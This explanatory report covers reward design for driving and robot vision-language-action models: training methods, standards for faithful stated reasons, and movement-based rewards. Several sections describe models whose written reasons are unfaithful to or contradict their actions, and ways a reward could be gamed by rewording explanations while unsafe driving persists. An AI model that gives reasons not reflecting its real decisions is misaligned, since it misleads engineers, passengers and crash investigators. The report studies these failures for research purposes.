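# Reward design for robots and vehicles that must give reasons for their actions

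## Background: machines that act and say why

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a machine-learning model that takes camera images and text as input and produces physical actions, such as steering and braking for a car or arm and gripper movements for a robot. Many VLAs also produce text, and developers now train some of them to explain their actions in writing.

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at a crossing as a car approaches. The model controlling the car outputs a plan to stop, together with the line "slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing". That line is a stated reason, meaning text that gives a model's grounds for acting, whether it comes before or after the action. A reasoning trace is a stated reason that comes before the action and is an input to the part of the model that produces the action.

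During training, developers can give a score, called the reward, to both a machine's action, such as braking, and the sentence explaining it, and adjust the model towards higher scores. Designing the reward means deciding how much the action and the explanation should each count, and what to do when the two conflict.

### The parts of a VLA

Most recent driving VLAs have two main parts. The larger is a vision-language model, a network that can describe pictures and answer questions about them, and it writes the reasoning trace. The smaller, usually called the action expert, turns the larger model's internal state into a trajectory, which is the planned path as a series of positions over the next few seconds. In Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, the vision-language model has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and the action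 expert has about 2 billion.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the first model in that family, sets out the order of operations. A vision encoder converts the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and the system adds a record of the car's own recent motion. The language model then writes the trace. Last, the action expert generates 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second, giving the acceleration and the curvature of the path. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions and headings. As a sequence this is

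$$[\text{images},\ \text{own motion},\ \text{reason},\ \text{trajectory}]$$

where each element depends on everything to its left.

At the crossing, the language model writes the sentence about the pedestrian before the action expert plans the braking. The action expert receives the language model's stored computations for that sentence, so the text can influence the movement. But it also receives the stored computations for the images and the motion record, so it could produce the same braking from the pedestrian in the image, regardless of what the sentence contains.

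Designs for robot arms vary more. OpenVLA, an open-source model for manipulation, has no separate action expert. Its language model outputs movements directly as tokens, with each component of a movement sorted into one of 256 bins. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind VLA that works in two stages. Given the task of sorting clothes, the model first writes a short-range step such as "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes", and then maps that step to motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) adds a second model above the VLA, a planner that can, for instance, look up local recycling rules and that passes the VLA one instruction at a time. Much of the text in these systems describes what to do next, whereas the driving text describes a cause in the scene. This difference matters when adapting a reward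 for reasons from cars to robot arms.

Writing out reasons also takes time. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) presents a manipulation model that mixes visual and verbal reasoning. It treats the added delay as a drawback inherent to all such models and lets its own model skip parts of the reasoning. A car can tolerate less delay than most robots. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model that runs on the vehicle's own computer and generates a trace only when needed, so on a routine stretch of road there may be no written reason to inspect.

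### How developers train one

Training usually has three steps: pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training gives the vision-language model its general knowledge of images and language. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA started from a model that had been trained on 3.7 million question-and-answer samples about images and video, with an emphasis on physical common sense. The team then trained it to output vehicle trajectories, each represented at that stage by 128 tokens.

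Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate examples. Each example holds a scene, a reference reason and the trajectory that an expert drove, and NVIDIA had 700,000 video segments with such reasons. SFT minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{reason}, \text{action} \mid \text{observation})$$

averaged over the examples. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model seen as a rule that turns what it observes into text and actions, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The expression is small when the policy gives high probability to the reference sentence and the expert's movement.

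During SFT, the model imitates correct examples and always continues from them, so it gets no feedback on the errors it makes when running on its own. *Alpamayo-R1* lists two resulting faults. The model may give ungrounded reasons, citing causes that are not in the scene, and its text may contradict its trajectory. In the running example, the first fault would be mentioning a pedestrian at an empty crossing, and the second would be a correct reason paired with a plan to accelerate.

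Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts. The policy produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt: here a stated reason together with the movement that goes with it. A scoring procedure returns a reward for the rollout, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. NVIDIA's team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several rollouts for the same situation and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean:

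$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Suppose that the policy makes four attempts at the crossing:

- rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.6;
- advantages +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3.

Training then favours the first attempt over the fourth. Only differences within the group matter, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing, and training would favour none of four equally bad attempts. The original version of GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, but Alpamayo-R1 does not. Alpamayo-R1 adds a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model, partly to keep the policy from over-optimising a noisy or biased reward. The formula treats points for good braking and points for good writing the same way.

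*VLA-Thinker* (2026) applies the same sequence, SFT followed by GRPO, to robot manipulation. Its model can call up visual information again while reasoning. The rewards are sparse, meaning that most steps of a long task earn no score of their own.

### From captions to reasoning traces

Work on driving systems that give written reasons for their actions predates VLAs. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one network to predict a car's acceleration and change of course and another to generate a sentence about it. They also built a dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), with more than 6,984 video clips. Human annotators watched dashboard recordings and wrote pairs such as "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The paper distinguishes rationalizations, which justify behaviour after the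 event, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. Kim and colleagues aimed for introspective explanations and tried to produce them by aligning the image regions that the two networks attended to.

The BDD-X annotators were explaining other people's driving, and could only infer from video what the driver was thinking. The dataset is still a standard benchmark, and *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations, uses BDD-X's human-written sentences as a realistic stand-in for driving commentary.

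The turning point for robot arms was *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), in which Zawalski, Chen and colleagues trained OpenVLA to write a chain of intermediate steps before each action: the task restated, a plan, the current sub-task, a simple movement such as "move left", the gripper's position in the image, and the location of every object. Across 314 real-world trials per method on a WidowX arm, including some with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the chain raised the success rate by 28 percentage points without any new robot demonstrations. However, the model had to generate about 350 tokens per time step instead of 7.

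That result came from SFT alone, with no reward on the text. Like the BDD-X captions, the text was reconstructed afterward. An automatic pipeline detected the objects and computed the movement labels from the robot's recorded motion, and a large language model wrote the plan and a brief explanation to fit them.

In 2025, reasoning models made reasoning traces a normal output. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 that September. Alpamayo-R1 followed for cars, and its reward covered the reasoning, the trajectory and the agreement between the two.

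In 2026 the models became larger and then smaller. NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August. Its *LLM Info* page from the same month described the published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres and that developers distil into smaller models for the road. Alpamayo 2 Edge, announced on 10 November, runs in the vehicle. NVIDIA trained it further with closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and its actions affect what it encounters next. NVIDIA reports that driving performance was 48.9% better than that of the best version without this step. The developers also used a trained judge, AlpaJudge, to score reasoning traces and supply rewards. In this report, a judge is any person or model that scores a stated reason.

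On the same day, Google DeepMind released its current robot model, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page describes it as its most advanced vision-language-action model, able to control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid. On 3 December NVIDIA (2026) extended the Alpamayo 2 Edge design to humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles. That version handles navigation and predicts waypoints from camera images and instructions. NVIDIA's released recipe for adapting it uses supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task, so a developer who follows it uses no reward for either the movement or the reasons. Work on rewarding movement and reasons is much further along for cars than for other robots.

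### Who asks for reasons, and what the law requires

Engineers have the most immediate use for the reasons a machine gives. A reasoning trace can help them locate a fault in perception, reasoning or action generation, as NVIDIA notes for Alpamayo 2 Super. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian at a crossing and its trace mentions only a clear road, an engineer will look first at perception. If the trace mentions the pedestrian, the engineer will instead suspect the action expert, which generates the action. Both inferences assume that the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action.

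Engineers also want reasons because models that write them can plan better. *Alpamayo-R1* compares three versions of a small model on difficult recorded scenes. Each version plans six paths, and the error is the average distance over six seconds between the expert's path and the closest of the six. The error was 0.994 metres for the version that produced only trajectories and 0.868 metres for the version that first wrote a reason. The third version wrote meta-actions, short labels such as "gentle decelerate", but no reasons. Its error was 0.928 metres, about half of the improvement.

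Safety assessors are a second audience. NVIDIA feeds the traces into its safety-validation process and cites their use in meeting ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Robot operators want to know what the machine will do next. The Gemini Robotics team found that people could predict the robot's next step by reading its trace, and Zawalski and colleagues let people correct a robot by editing its faulty reasoning in ordinary language. For passengers, NVIDIA lists a car that speaks its reasoning and answers questions in the cabin. Crash investigators have the strictest need, because a plausible explanation that was not the real reason the car braked could mislead an inquiry.

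Legal requirements are narrower. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires an on-board recorder that logs time-stamped events, such as the system's activation, a request that the driver take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Manufacturers can comply by logging event codes rather than sentences. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation using a system, but only for decisions about them in listed fields such as employment and credit. This right does not cover braking at a crossing. Neither text obliges a car or a robot to state its reasons, though national regulators may have other requirements.

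### Why the reward is hard to get right

A judge can grade a sentence in seconds, and grade very large numbers of them, from the text, a reference reason and perhaps an image. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 3.7 million reasoning traces. Evaluating a policy by watching it act is far slower. The closed-loop simulator tests in *Alpamayo-R1* cover 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, at most 25 minutes of driving, and the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths whatever the car does. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per method on a physical arm and had to set up each one.

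Text is also easy to make convincing. "Slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing" reads equally well whether the car stops short of the line or slides over it. Suppose a developer adds a movement score and a text score, each between 0 and 1. In one rollout, the car brakes in good time but gives a clumsy explanation, for a total reward of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. In another, it brakes late but gives an excellent explanation, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The group's mean is 1.3, so the late-braking rollout has a positive advantage and GRPO reinforces it.

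## Deciding what the reasons are for

A text score of 0.9 is hard to interpret until the designer has decided what a good reason must achieve. Engineers, passengers and crash investigators want different things from a reason, so a reward that serves one group can fail the others. Most of their demands fall under four standards: the reason improves the action, agrees with it, is grounded in the scene, or is faithful.

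### Four standards

A reason improves the action if writing it makes the machine act better, even if the reason is wrong. Suppose a car writes "slowing for the cyclist" at a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting and there is no cyclist. If writing this makes the car brake at a better time, the reason is useful but ungrounded.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call useful reasoning "functional" and examine whether better driving comes with better reasons. An annotator compared the reasons that an Alpamayo model wrote for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The later version's sideways error fell most reliably in scenes where its reasons were also better. But it also fell where neither version's reason was grounded, and where the annotator preferred the earlier version's reason. The sample is small once divided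 into these groups, and Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive.

Even when a true statement accompanies a better path, the statement may not have caused the improvement. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes a way to check this when a vision-language model writes a sheet of facts about the scene for a driving planner. It compares the result with two controls, one that uses facts shuffled in from another scene and one that changes the same frames without using any facts. If the controls helped as much, the content of the facts would have contributed nothing.

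A reason agrees with the action if the machine does what the words describe. If a car slows at an empty crossing and writes "slowing for the pedestrian", its reason agrees with the action but fails on grounding, because there is no pedestrian.

A grounded reason mentions only things present in the scene, but the movement may still contradict it. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add a cyclist to the road ahead of a car. Two models recognised the hazard but did not act as their text described. A planner trained on trajectory error alone wrote that it should slow down but sped up, and Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

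A faithful reason has to reflect the process that produced the action, including its mistakes. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested a car from the company Motional that displays the concepts behind its planner's choices. On a closed site, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone while the display showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", though no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with the same concept active. The explanation was faithful, because the planner had mistaken the scene for one with a stopped vehicle, but it was not grounded in the actual scene.

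The same tests produced the opposite case. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but it did so because separate rule-based systems overruled the planner, which gave the cyclist concept a probability below 1% and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. "Stopping for the cyclist" would have been a natural explanation. It is grounded and agrees with the movement, so a judge who had only the video and that sentence would have found nothing wrong.

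### The policy as a chain

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to define. Foutter and colleagues write the observation as $o$, the reasoning steps as $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ and the action as $a$. Their driving model has three steps: a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a meta-action such as "yield" or "lane keeping". Any model that writes before it acts fits the expression

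$$\pi_\theta(a, z \mid o) = \pi_\theta(a \mid z, o)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(z_k \mid z_{<k}, o)$$

where $z_{<k}$ stands for the steps before step $k$. This follows from the rules of probability and guarantees nothing about faithfulness. The observation appears in every factor, so the action could depend on the images and ignore the text.

For a faithful policy, Foutter and colleagues posit something much stricter:

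$$\pi_\theta(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\prod_{k=2}^{K}p(z_k \mid z_{k-1})\; p(a \mid z_K)$$

Here each element depends only on the one before it. The scene determines the description, which determines the justification, which determines the meta-action, which determines the trajectory. The camera images can therefore affect the steering and brakes only through this chain.

Whether a policy really works this way is a question about what would happen if someone changed the text. The notation $\mathrm{do}(z_k = z')$ means that an experimenter overwrites step $k$ with a new value $z'$ instead of letting the model write it. Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if, for every step and every replacement,

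$$p\big(a \mid o,\ z_{<k},\ \mathrm{do}(z_k = z')\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\ldots,z_K} p(z_{k+1},\ldots,z_K \mid z')\; p(a \mid z_K)$$

The left side is what the policy does after the overwrite, and the right side is what it would do if the new text, and any later steps that follow from it, were the only influence on the action. In the paper's example, an experimenter changes the meta-action from "lane keeping" to "turn right". A mechanistically faithful policy must then plan a right turn, even though the images imply driving straight.

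Consistency is an easier standard to check, because a judge can assess it by comparing the recorded text with the scene and the trajectory. The description must fit the images, the justification must fit the description, and the car's subsequent actions must match the text. The judge can check very large numbers of rollouts this way without intervening on the model. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, that rewards a policy for passing such checks.

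However, an action can be consistent with a stated reason without depending on it. Two cars might approach the same crossing, write "slowing for the pedestrian" and brake identically, even though car A's braking depends on the sentence and car B's depends only on the image. Every consistency check gives both cars the same result, but an experimenter can tell them apart by replacing the sentence with "crossing clear, continuing". Car A then drives on, while car B still brakes. Foutter and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

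Even "necessary" needs a qualification, because the proof assumes that each step is a sensible reading of the one before it. Motional's phantom vehicle violates that assumption because the concept governed the braking but did not fit the scene. A model that always wrote "left" before turning right, and turned right whenever an experimenter inserted "left", would also respond to interventions but fail a consistency check. A failed check therefore reveals a fault, but the fault may lie in perception or word use rather than in the link between text and action.

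### Must the action go through the words?

A car that followed the chain literally would drive poorly. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and its text is "slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing". If the crossing is 30 metres away, the car needs to decelerate at about 1.7 metres per second squared to stop there. If it is 10 metres away, the car needs to decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. The text is the same in both cases, so an action expert that received only the text could not determine how hard to brake.

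Longer text helps to some extent. Zawalski and colleagues had their robot arm write a chain of reasoning that included object locations, which give some of the geometry in numbers. But writing that much text at every step is far too slow for a car at a crossing.

Foutter and colleagues themselves call the chain a strong assumption. They adopt it partly because it lets them check each link separately, and their trained policy still has access to the images when it plans. It would be more reasonable to require the words to determine the manoeuvre, with its details depending on the images. The last factor then becomes $p(a \mid z_K, o)$. Replacing "yield" with "continue" should still change what the car does, while the distance to the crossing determines how hard it brakes.

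Leaving a direct route from the cameras to the action may also be safer. If the model omits the pedestrian from its text and writes "crossing clear", a car that acts only on that text will drive on, while a car that also has the direct route may still brake. Motional's car stopped for the cyclist only because its backup systems did not rely on the planner's concepts.

However, a direct route can make the text irrelevant. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) concludes that the models it tests plan mainly from vision and the car's recent motion, and produce almost the same trajectory whatever reason the researchers insert. An operator who corrects a robot by editing its written plan, as Zawalski and colleagues allowed, needs the action to follow the text even when the images suggest something else. A machine cannot both fully obey the text and be fully protected against errors in it, so the designer has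 to decide which matters more for that machine.

### Before the action, after it, or from a separate explainer

Unlike a reason written afterwards, a reasoning trace can influence the action it explains. Coming before the action does not by itself show that the trace is more faithful.

Kim and colleagues distinguish rationalisations from introspective explanations more by where the text comes from than by when it is produced. If the image has in effect already determined that the network will brake before it generates any text, its reasoning trace is a rationalisation, even though the trace comes before the action. A sentence generated after the action can still be introspective if it draws on the computations that selected the action. A separate explainer that receives only the video and the path has no access to those computations, much as the annotators of BDD-X had to guess at another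 driver's thinking.

Whether a model writes its reasons before or after it produces a movement changes what a reward can achieve. Suppose training rewards agreement between text and movement. A model that writes afterwards can earn the reward by describing the trajectory it has already produced, without driving any better. A model that writes first has to produce a movement that fits its words, or choose words that fit the movement it is likely to make. If the explainer is wholly separate, a reward on the text has no effect on the driving, so a badly designed text reward can't make the driving worse. The explainer can still learn to sound convincing, however.

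The system in Motional's car, CW-Net, avoids the question of order by making the explanation part of the decision. Motional's original planner generated a set of candidate paths, encoded each path together with the scene as a vector $v_i$, and scored how human-like it was. Kenny and colleagues removed the scoring layer and put two new layers in its place:

$$c_i = C(v_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i)$$

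The classifier $C$ converts the vector into probabilities for named concepts such as "Close to cyclist". The layer $R'$ then uses only those probabilities to score the path, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner uses these scores while driving, and they are not training rewards. The team trained the new layers on scenes with concept labels and on the original planner's choices, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the driving results stayed within 1% of the original planner's on every measure.

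CW-Net thus satisfies the chain assumption only in choosing between candidate paths, which it does using the concepts. The paths come from a generator that has access to the full scene. CW-Net meets the assumption through its architecture, without a judge or a reward for text.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which announced the work's publication in *Nature* in September 2026, quotes Kenny as saying that this design "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The guarantee is real but narrow. The display has a fixed list of concepts and cannot explain why the planner mistook an empty lane for one with a stopped vehicle. In the 2024 preprint, the classifier's mean accuracy was 54% and its precision was 23%, so fewer than one in four of the concepts it detected matched the label. The car still drove almost exactly as before, which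 suggests that the probabilities, on which its actions depend, carry information beyond what the concept names describe.

People still found the explanations useful. In an online study, 120 participants saw reconstructions of three situations from the track and rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first idea of what the car was doing. Ratings averaged 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 among those who saw a generic one. In one of the situations, the phantom vehicle, the explanation helped because it exposed an error.

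### Does writing reasons improve driving?

The most direct evidence comes from NVIDIA's comparison of versions of Alpamayo-R1 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any reward was used. On ordinary scenes, with the route supplied, the six-second error was 0.834 metres for a small model trained on trajectories alone and 0.794 metres, about 5% lower, for one that also learned to write reasons. On NVIDIA's difficult scenes, the error was about 13% lower with reasons. Without route information, learning to write reasons lowered the error on ordinary scenes by less than 2% for the small model and by 7% for a model six times larger.

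These are open-loop results, which compare a plan with a recording. NVIDIA also let the models drive in its simulator, AlpaSim, through 75 difficult scenarios without route information:

| Measure | Trajectory only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
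| The same, leaving out close encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The reduction in off-road driving is substantial. The difference in close encounters is about one scenario in 75, well within the error ranges. (The abstract of NVIDIA's report gives a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the results that figure is for off-road events.) Once close encounters caused by others are excluded, the distance between events hardly changes.

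Both models learned from the same driving data, so the written reasons plausibly caused the improvement. But the better model was trained on example reasons and also wrote reasons while driving, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) points towards training. When the text was removed at run time, planning became slightly better for Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and a third model, and slightly worse for a fourth.

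Work on robot arms helps to explain how that could happen. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), Chen and colleagues examined three hypotheses about why reasoning improves a robot's policy:

- Learning to predict the reasons gives the network better internal representations of the scene and task.
- The reasons act as a curriculum, with intermediate lessons that make the actions easier to learn.
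- The reasons make the policy more expressive, so that it can represent more complicated behaviour.

If either of the first two hypotheses is right, most of the benefit is in the parameters by the time training ends, and the robot does not need to write anything while it works. Chen and colleagues isolated the mechanisms in simulation and found two methods that kept the improvement without the delay, then confirmed that both work on real manipulation tasks. One method trains the policy on reasoning beforehand, and the other drops the reasoning at run time. None of the three hypotheses requires the final text to be faithful.

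Song and colleagues reached a more sceptical view for cars, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They trained driving models with and without written reasoning, found that planning could remain strong without it, and proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of planning and not a cause. But comparing separately trained models, as NVIDIA also did, measures how much training with written reasoning helps. It cannot establish whether a particular model's trajectory depends on the sentence it has just written.

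Driving well in the AlpaSim simulator does not require written reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a release of open driving software from November, describes a policy with 68 million parameters that outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 there. The policy takes two frames from the front camera, the car's speed and optional points along the route, and its planner produces a path without generating any text. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*.

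Reasons may still be useful, because the models differ in many other ways. KE:SAI trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving, including about 7 hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, whereas Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000 hours of NVIDIA's data. KE:SAI's training was also designed to prevent shortcuts. It withheld the car's speed at first, because a policy that has the speed from the start tends to maintain it and brake too late for the car ahead. Given this result, a developer whose only aim is better driving should compare the resources needed for written reasons with those needed for a better training recipe.

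### From purpose to reward terms

The purpose of the reasons determines what the reward must contain. Every such reward needs a term that scores the movement itself, because no explanation makes up for hitting a pedestrian.

| Purpose of the reason | Standard | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better driving or manipulation | Improves the action | A movement reward only |
| Telling an operator or passenger what the machine will do next | Agrees with the action | Movement and agreement rewards |
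| Telling a passenger what on the road matters | Grounded, and agrees with the action | The same, plus a judge that can check the text against the scene |
| Finding faults or investigating a crash | Faithful | Interventions on the text, or an architecture that forces the action through it |

For the first purpose, the reasons need not be in words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a model that reasons by proposing one-second blocks of movement and predicting, in an internal code, how the scene would develop. The proposals use the same vocabulary as the final trajectory. Passengers could not read this reasoning, but that doesn't matter to a developer who wants only a better path.

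The last purpose is the most demanding, because no score based on the text and the recorded movement can establish faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues consider interventions generally impractical to optimise directly, so they reward consistency instead. This is risky when the reasons are meant for finding faults. For example, a model might brake for a phantom vehicle and write "approaching stopped vehicle". A judge of grounding would mark the sentence down, although an engineer would need it to find the fault. Training could raise the text score by correcting the model's perception, so that the car no longer brakes, but it could raise the score just as much by changing the sentence to "slowing for the traffic cone" while the car still brakes for the phantom vehicle.

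## Rewarding the movement itself

Rewording an explanation does not change a score based only on movement. A car that brakes for a nonexistent vehicle loses points for stopping in an empty lane, whatever reason it gives. The designer still has to define good movement in terms a program can compute, and each common definition misses something.

### Distance to an expert's path

The simplest definition is closeness to what a human driver did in the same scene. The trajectory reward for Alpamayo-R1 starts from this and adds two further terms:

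$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_1 d^2 + \lambda_2 c + \lambda_3 j$$

In the formula, $d$ is the distance between the planned path and the expert's, and it is squared. The indicator $c$ equals 1 if the planned path hits something and 0 otherwise. Jerk, $j$, is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as lurching. Each $\lambda$ is a weight. All three quantities grow as the driving gets worse, so the printed formula is a sum of penalties. The weights must be negative for it to serve as a reward, because positive weights would make training favour collisions.

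Scoring a plan by its distance to the expert's path has practical advantages. The recorded path reflects many behaviors, such as stopping at red lights, following the route and leaving room for cyclists, without anyone having to write rules for them. The score can also rank two safe plans, and computing it doesn't require a simulator. NVIDIA's team included it to keep learning stable and the driving smooth.

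The drawback is that a recording contains one path, while most scenes allow several good ones. Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, make this objection to imitation in general. Take the crossing again, with the car 30 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. The pedestrian is waiting on the kerb, and the expert, expecting them to stay there, drove on at constant speed. The policy might produce either of these plans for the next six seconds:

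| Plan | Average distance from the expert | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brake evenly and stop at the crossing | 10 m | 180 m² |
| Keep the expert's speed, 1 m closer to the kerb, and hit the pedestrian | 1 m | 1 m² |

The stopping car falls behind the expert by $\tfrac{5}{6}t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, or 30 metres by the end. Measured by average squared distance, the safe stop is 180 times as bad as running into the pedestrian. The collision term reverses that order only if the penalty for a collision exceeds 179 square metres of average squared deviation. Where both choices are safe, such as passing a parked van now or waiting for a larger gap, the collision term is zero for both, and the policy loses points simply for differing from the driver.

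Recordings from many drivers create a further problem. Suppose half the experts stop at this crossing and half drive on, in scenes the policy cannot tell apart. The path with the lowest expected squared distance is the average of the two, which takes the car over the crossing at about 7 metres per second, although none of the experts drove that way.

### Collision checks, comfort and simulator scores

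Checks for collisions and for leaving the road don't depend on the expert's choice, but they record only whether the event happened. A plan that misses a pedestrian by five centimetres scores the same as one that leaves two metres, and a touch at walking pace gets the same penalty as an impact at 50 km/h. Since GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of rollouts, a collision check also has no effect when all or none of the sampled plans collide.

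Comfort terms that penalise jerk can conflict with safety. A car that goes from no braking to 8 metres per second squared in a fifth of a second has a jerk of 40 metres per second cubed. If its braking instead builds to 1.7 metres per second squared over one second, the jerk is 1.7 metres per second cubed. When a pedestrian steps out at the last moment, the plan that avoids hitting them gets the largest comfort penalty.

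NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, combines several checks into one number, the PDM score (PDMS). It simulates a plan for a few seconds and computes

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC checks that the car is never about to hit something, and C checks comfort. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that causes a crash with another car scores zero however fast and smooth it is. A car that stays parked on a clear road still scores 7/12, or 0.58, because it gets full marks for everything except progress.

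PDMS also misses red-light violations, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DriveReward*. They describe a fork where the route goes right but the planned path continues safely straight ahead, and the plan gets a high score even though the car is going the wrong way. The comfort score barely distinguishes one plan from another, because nearly every path in their data earned full marks.

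The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score with nine parts, including traffic lights, lane keeping and driving direction. Each added rule needs its own labels, such as the state of every traffic light or the position of every lane boundary, and most recorded driving lacks them.

### Learned reward models for driving

A learned reward model estimates the score from camera images and the planned path, so developers can use it on recordings without those labels. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the engineering company Bosch, trained a small network of this kind, which they call a reward world model. It predicts eight of the nine parts of the extended NAVSIM score and adds them up with weights:

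$$\hat{R} = \sum_m w_m\,\hat{r}_m$$

Recordings of good driving contain few bad paths, so the network learned from the simulator's scores for a wide range of paths, including half-finished ones from the planner's generation process and thousands of typical human trajectories. The network then replaced the simulator during reinforcement learning.

The team calls this inverse reinforcement learning, a term that usually means inferring a reward from expert behaviour. Here the network learns to imitate a rule-based score, so it has the same gaps as the rules and adds its own errors. The weighted sum also weakens a safeguard in PDMS, where a crash brings the total to zero. With the sum, good progress can partly make up for a predicted collision.

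The team left the ninth part, extended comfort, out of the reward because it needs two simulations per scene. On the first stage of NAVSIM's hard benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the overall score from 74.4 to 74.9, but extended comfort, which was not rewarded, fell from 76.0 to 72.4.

DriveReward-1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the car maker Xiaomi EV and Tsinghua University, covers two of the gaps in PDMS. Its inputs are a front camera image, the navigation instruction, the car's speed and acceleration, and the path to be judged. It first writes an assessment of the path and then gives its scores as text. To train it, Chen and colleagues needed examples of bad driving, so they added paths from other situations and from imperfect planners to each recorded scene. The labels came from three sources:

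| What the model judges | Source of the correct answer | Accuracy of DriveReward-1B | Best general model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | Simulator | 80.6% | 64.2% |
| Staying on the drivable area | Simulator | 81.2% | 63.9% |
| Following the route command | Distance between the path's endpoint and the expert's | 99.9% | 80.1% |
| Obeying red lights and solid lines | Another vision-language model | 97.6% | 80.6% |

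The two highest figures, for the command check and for red lights and solid lines, need careful reading. The command check measures the sideways distance between the end of the path and the end of the expert's, so it is still a mild form of imitation distance. The figure for red lights and solid lines measures agreement with Qwen3.5, the larger model that produced the labels, so repeating Qwen3.5's mistakes about the traffic rules counts as correct. On collisions, which the simulator checks independently, the model is wrong about one time in five. That accuracy figure does not separate false alarms from missed collisions, which are the more dangerous error in a reward.

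Using the model as a reward in reinforcement learning still raised the PDMS of three driving models by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The score of InternVL3-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, rose from 80.8 to 82.2. It made more progress and stayed on the road more often, but its collision score did not change and its time-to-collision score fell slightly.

DriveReward-1B's written assessment explains a judgement of the car's path, but the driving policy never receives this assessment. The scores that follow the assessment may not depend on it, as with any reasoning trace.

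Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, use language in another way. Their policy writes nothing, but part of its reward comes from comparing pictures with sentences. A model called CLIP converts images and text into vectors, and the cosine similarity $\text{sim}$ between two vectors indicates how well a picture matches a sentence. For an overhead view $o$ of the traffic, the first part of the reward is

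$$R_{\text{static}}(o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(o,\ l_{\text{pos}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(o,\ l_{\text{neg}})$$

where $l_{\text{pos}}$ is "The road is clear with no car accidents" and $l_{\text{neg}}$ is "Two cars have collided with each other on the road".

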